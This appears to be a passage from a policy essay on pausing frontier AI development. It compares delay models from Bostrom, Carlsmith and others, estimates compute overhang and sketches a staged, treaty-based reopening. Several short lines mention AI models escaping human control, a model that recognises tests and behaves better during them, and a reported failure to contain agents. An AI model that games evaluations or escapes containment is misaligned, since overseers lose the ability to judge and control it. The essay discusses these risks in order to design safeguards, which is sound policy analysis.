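This is true for any x below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also asks how long people should wait if safety research reduces the risk over time, and the answer is usually less than ten years. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If it falls by half each year, the best delay is 3.9 years, because most of the improvement comes quickly. If it falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If it falls by only 1 percent of its value each year, launching immediately is best in his model, because waiting achieves so little.

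These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Valuing each future year of life 3 percent less than the year before changes that last answer from no delay to 29 years. The model also counts only people who are alive now. In the preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that a full judgement would have to include other factors, especially the risk to humanity's whole future. Barnett notes that Bostrom took that wider view two decades ago and concluded that a delay of over 10 million years might be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Most of the difference between a delay of ten years and one of ten million years comes from how much future generations count.

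Critics object to the paper's conclusion as well as its method. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls its case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and Bostrom's model implies that older people are among those who should want an earlier launch. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, which is much lower than Bostrom's figure, and that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk than humanity should.

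Carlsmith makes the trade-off easier to see by looking at one year at a time. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. He puts the yearly risk that something other than AI will destroy civilisation, such as an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1 percent. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would remove one of these dangers entirely. If the danger is m per year, and a year of safety work would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe from r₀ to r₁, waiting that year is worthwhile when

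r₀ − r₁ > m × (1 − r₁)

The table applies this rule to an AI risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year.

| Yearly danger while waiting (m) | What it measures | AI risk at which to stop waiting | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Bostrom's death rate for people now alive | 20% | None |
| 0.75% | Carlsmith's death rate for people now alive | 7% | 10 years |
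| 0.1% | Carlsmith's risk to civilisation | 1% | 29 years |

Carlsmith thinks the annual death rate Bostrom uses is too high. Bostrom gets 2.5 percent by dividing one by the 40 years people have left. The actual rate is lower today because much of the world's population is young, but it will rise as people now alive age. So Carlsmith's figure is better for a halt of a few years, while Bostrom's becomes more realistic for a halt of several decades.

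Carlsmith concludes that several years of delay would probably be worthwhile if governments could start and stop the ban rationally. He is less sure about a delay of decades. A thirty-year ban is easiest to defend if one gives great weight to future generations and expects safety research to keep progressing throughout. That progress is uncertain, since the ban would limit the models that researchers could study.

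The economic loss also grows the longer the ban lasts. Heninger guesses that officials in 2023 expected advanced AI to add one percentage point to yearly growth. If they were right, incomes would be about 9 percent lower after ten years of a ban than they would have been without it, and about 26 percent lower after thirty. Barnett thinks AI could make people several orders of magnitude richer, in which case the loss would be far larger. These figures exclude any growth that existing models would provide during the ban.

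Governments could make waiting less harmful by allowing AI for narrow uses, especially medicine. Bostrom calculates that if the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90 percent, people could wait 50 years with about the same risk of death as they now face in less than ten. The MIRI draft would let its technical body exempt medical technology, even from the cap on training. But clinical trials are slow, so death rates might not fall much for a long time.

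Bostrom would also pause later. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study a system with roughly human-level abilities, so he favours building one quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because a dangerous model would need controls on inference as well as training, and could speed up the research that leads to superintelligence. Bostrom's plan works only if developers can contain such a system while they study it. OpenAI's failure to contain its agents in July 2026 is a reason to doubt that they can.

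### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of chips, data and ideas that builds up during a ban and could produce a sudden jump in capability when the ban ends. Its size depends on what the ban covers. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing AI, warns that if a temporary ban stopped large training runs but not work on hardware and algorithms, progress after it ended might be much faster than if there had been no ban, and the international race more intense.

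The table gives a rough calculation of how much a ban's coverage matters by comparing two five-year halts. Before a ban, the computation used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, the midpoint of an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, and methods become about three times as efficient each year. Together these multiply effective computation by about 13.5 each year. The calculation assumes that the largest possible training run grows in line with the world's stock of chips. The growth rates for the wider ban are guesses.

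| What the ban covers | Growth in chips | Improvement in methods | Possible jump at the end | Equivalent at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 119-fold (2.6 a year) | 243-fold (3 a year) | 29,000-fold | 4 years of progress |
| Training, research and chip production | 2-fold | 3.7-fold (1.3 a year) | 7-fold | 9 months of progress |

A five-year ban that covered only training would hold capability back and then release about four years of progress at once. Safety researchers would have gained time, but nobody would have had experience with intermediate models. Barnett warns that the prospect of such a jump could keep a ban in place.

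A wider ban that also restricts research and chips would be more burdensome but easier to end, because it would leave a smaller overhang. The hardwired pause would limit the hardware overhang most, since few chips suitable for training would remain.

### A staged release: an illustration

Governments could also limit the jump by raising the training threshold in steps. This would resemble the gradual opening of nuclear power and OpenAI's proposal to raise a limit on superintelligence as confidence grows. Carlsmith favours something similar, with restrictions that continue at each new level of capability and a realistic way for developers to qualify for the next. He does not suggest numbers. The following scheme only illustrates how the steps might work.

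Suppose that the ban has held the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP and that each stage raises it tenfold and lasts three years.

| Years since reopening began | Largest legal training run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Twice gpt-oss-120B, from 2025 |
| 3 | 10²⁶ FLOP | A fifth of Grok 4, also from 2025 |
| 6 | 10²⁷ FLOP | Twice Grok 4 |

Each stage would have the same requirements:

- **Tests.** In the first year a few developers would train models at the new limit in monitored facilities, perhaps the scientific preserves of the hardwired pause. Independent teams would measure whether the models could do AI research, help to make weapons or escape human control.
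- **A waiting period.** If the models passed, the public could use them for two years while inspectors looked for problems that the tests had missed. The limit would not rise again during that time.
- **A means of reversal.** Developers would keep the weights in monitored facilities and could not publish them. If a serious problem appeared, the authority could shut the models down and restore the old limit.

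The first two stages would be fairly safe because they would stay below the scale of models that people used before the ban. Inspectors could use them to check whether their tests predicted models' real behaviour before anyone exceeded that scale.

Testing can't rule out rare failures. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, testers can be about 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 similar cases. A popular model answers millions of requests a day, so even that rate could mean thousands of failures daily. The result also wouldn't apply to ordinary use if the model recognises the tests and behaves better during them. The waiting period would help with ordinary faults, but less with a model that behaved well until it had an opportunity to do harm.

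Better methods would make each step larger than the increase in the computation limit. If efficiency rose 1.3-fold a year, it would more than double over a three-year stage, and a tenfold increase in computation would have the same effect as a 22-fold increase at the old efficiency. To keep the effective increase at tenfold, the authority would have to raise the limit only 4.6-fold. If efficiency rose threefold a year, methods alone would produce a 27-fold gain, and the authority would have to cut the limit by almost two thirds to keep the effective increase at tenfold. It would therefore need to measure capability as well as count FLOP.

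The authority could not fully reverse a relaxation either. It could switch off a model, but developers would remember how they had built it, and hospitals or businesses might have come to depend on it. Anyone who had stolen the weights could keep using them. The scheme would work only if chip inspections continued after the ban was relaxed, probably for as long as anyone thought larger models were dangerous. After a ban on training alone, releasing the 29,000-fold overhang would take four or five stages, or more than twelve years. Companies with idle chips would press governments to go faster throughout that time.

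### Expiry, renewal or no end date

A treaty can end on a fixed date, lapse unless its members renew it, or continue until they agree to stop. A fixed date is predictable, and nobody has to persuade the members to lift the ban. It would also reassure buyers of the hardwired pause's inference-only chips. But the ban would end even if nobody had solved alignment. As the date approached, companies and governments would have a reason to stockpile chips and prepare secret plans, which would make the overhang worse.

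Bostrom's model gives some support to basing the decision on evidence rather than a fixed delay. He compares a fixed delay with a policy of launching only when safety tests go well. In one of his scenarios, testing extends the average delay from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduces the risk of catastrophe at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another, it shortens the average delay from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the risk slightly, from 15 to 17 percent. The gains are modest because he assumes the tests are crude, and they depend on leaders being willing to act on the results.

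If members vote periodically on whether to continue the ban, its survival depends heavily on what happens when they disagree. Suppose the United States and China vote every five years, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of wanting to continue. If the ban lapses unless both agree to renew it, it has a 64 percent chance of surviving each vote and an 11 percent chance of surviving all five votes in thirty years. If it continues unless both agree to end it, the chance of surviving all five is 82 percent. The votes would not be fully independent, because the two governments would often respond to the same evidence, but the default would still matter a great deal.

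Both superpowers would have to agree to loosen the ban in the MIRI draft, which protects well against lifting it too early but makes Barnett's prediction more likely to come true. Scher and colleagues chose to prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment will be, and leaders could still decide later that a shorter one was enough. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed a middle course, with a first term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995, after a quarter of a century of experience with its inspections, they made it permanent.

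Carlsmith mentions sunset clauses, which end a power automatically unless someone renews it, as one way to stop the institutions behind a ban from becoming entrenched. A treaty could apply them only to the strictest restrictions, such as the rules on publishing research, so that these lapsed every few years unless the members renewed them, while chip inspections continued indefinitely. Governments would then have to keep justifying the prohibitions that do the most damage to ordinary science, and they could still track the hardware they would need to monitor if they wanted to restore a lapsed prohibition.
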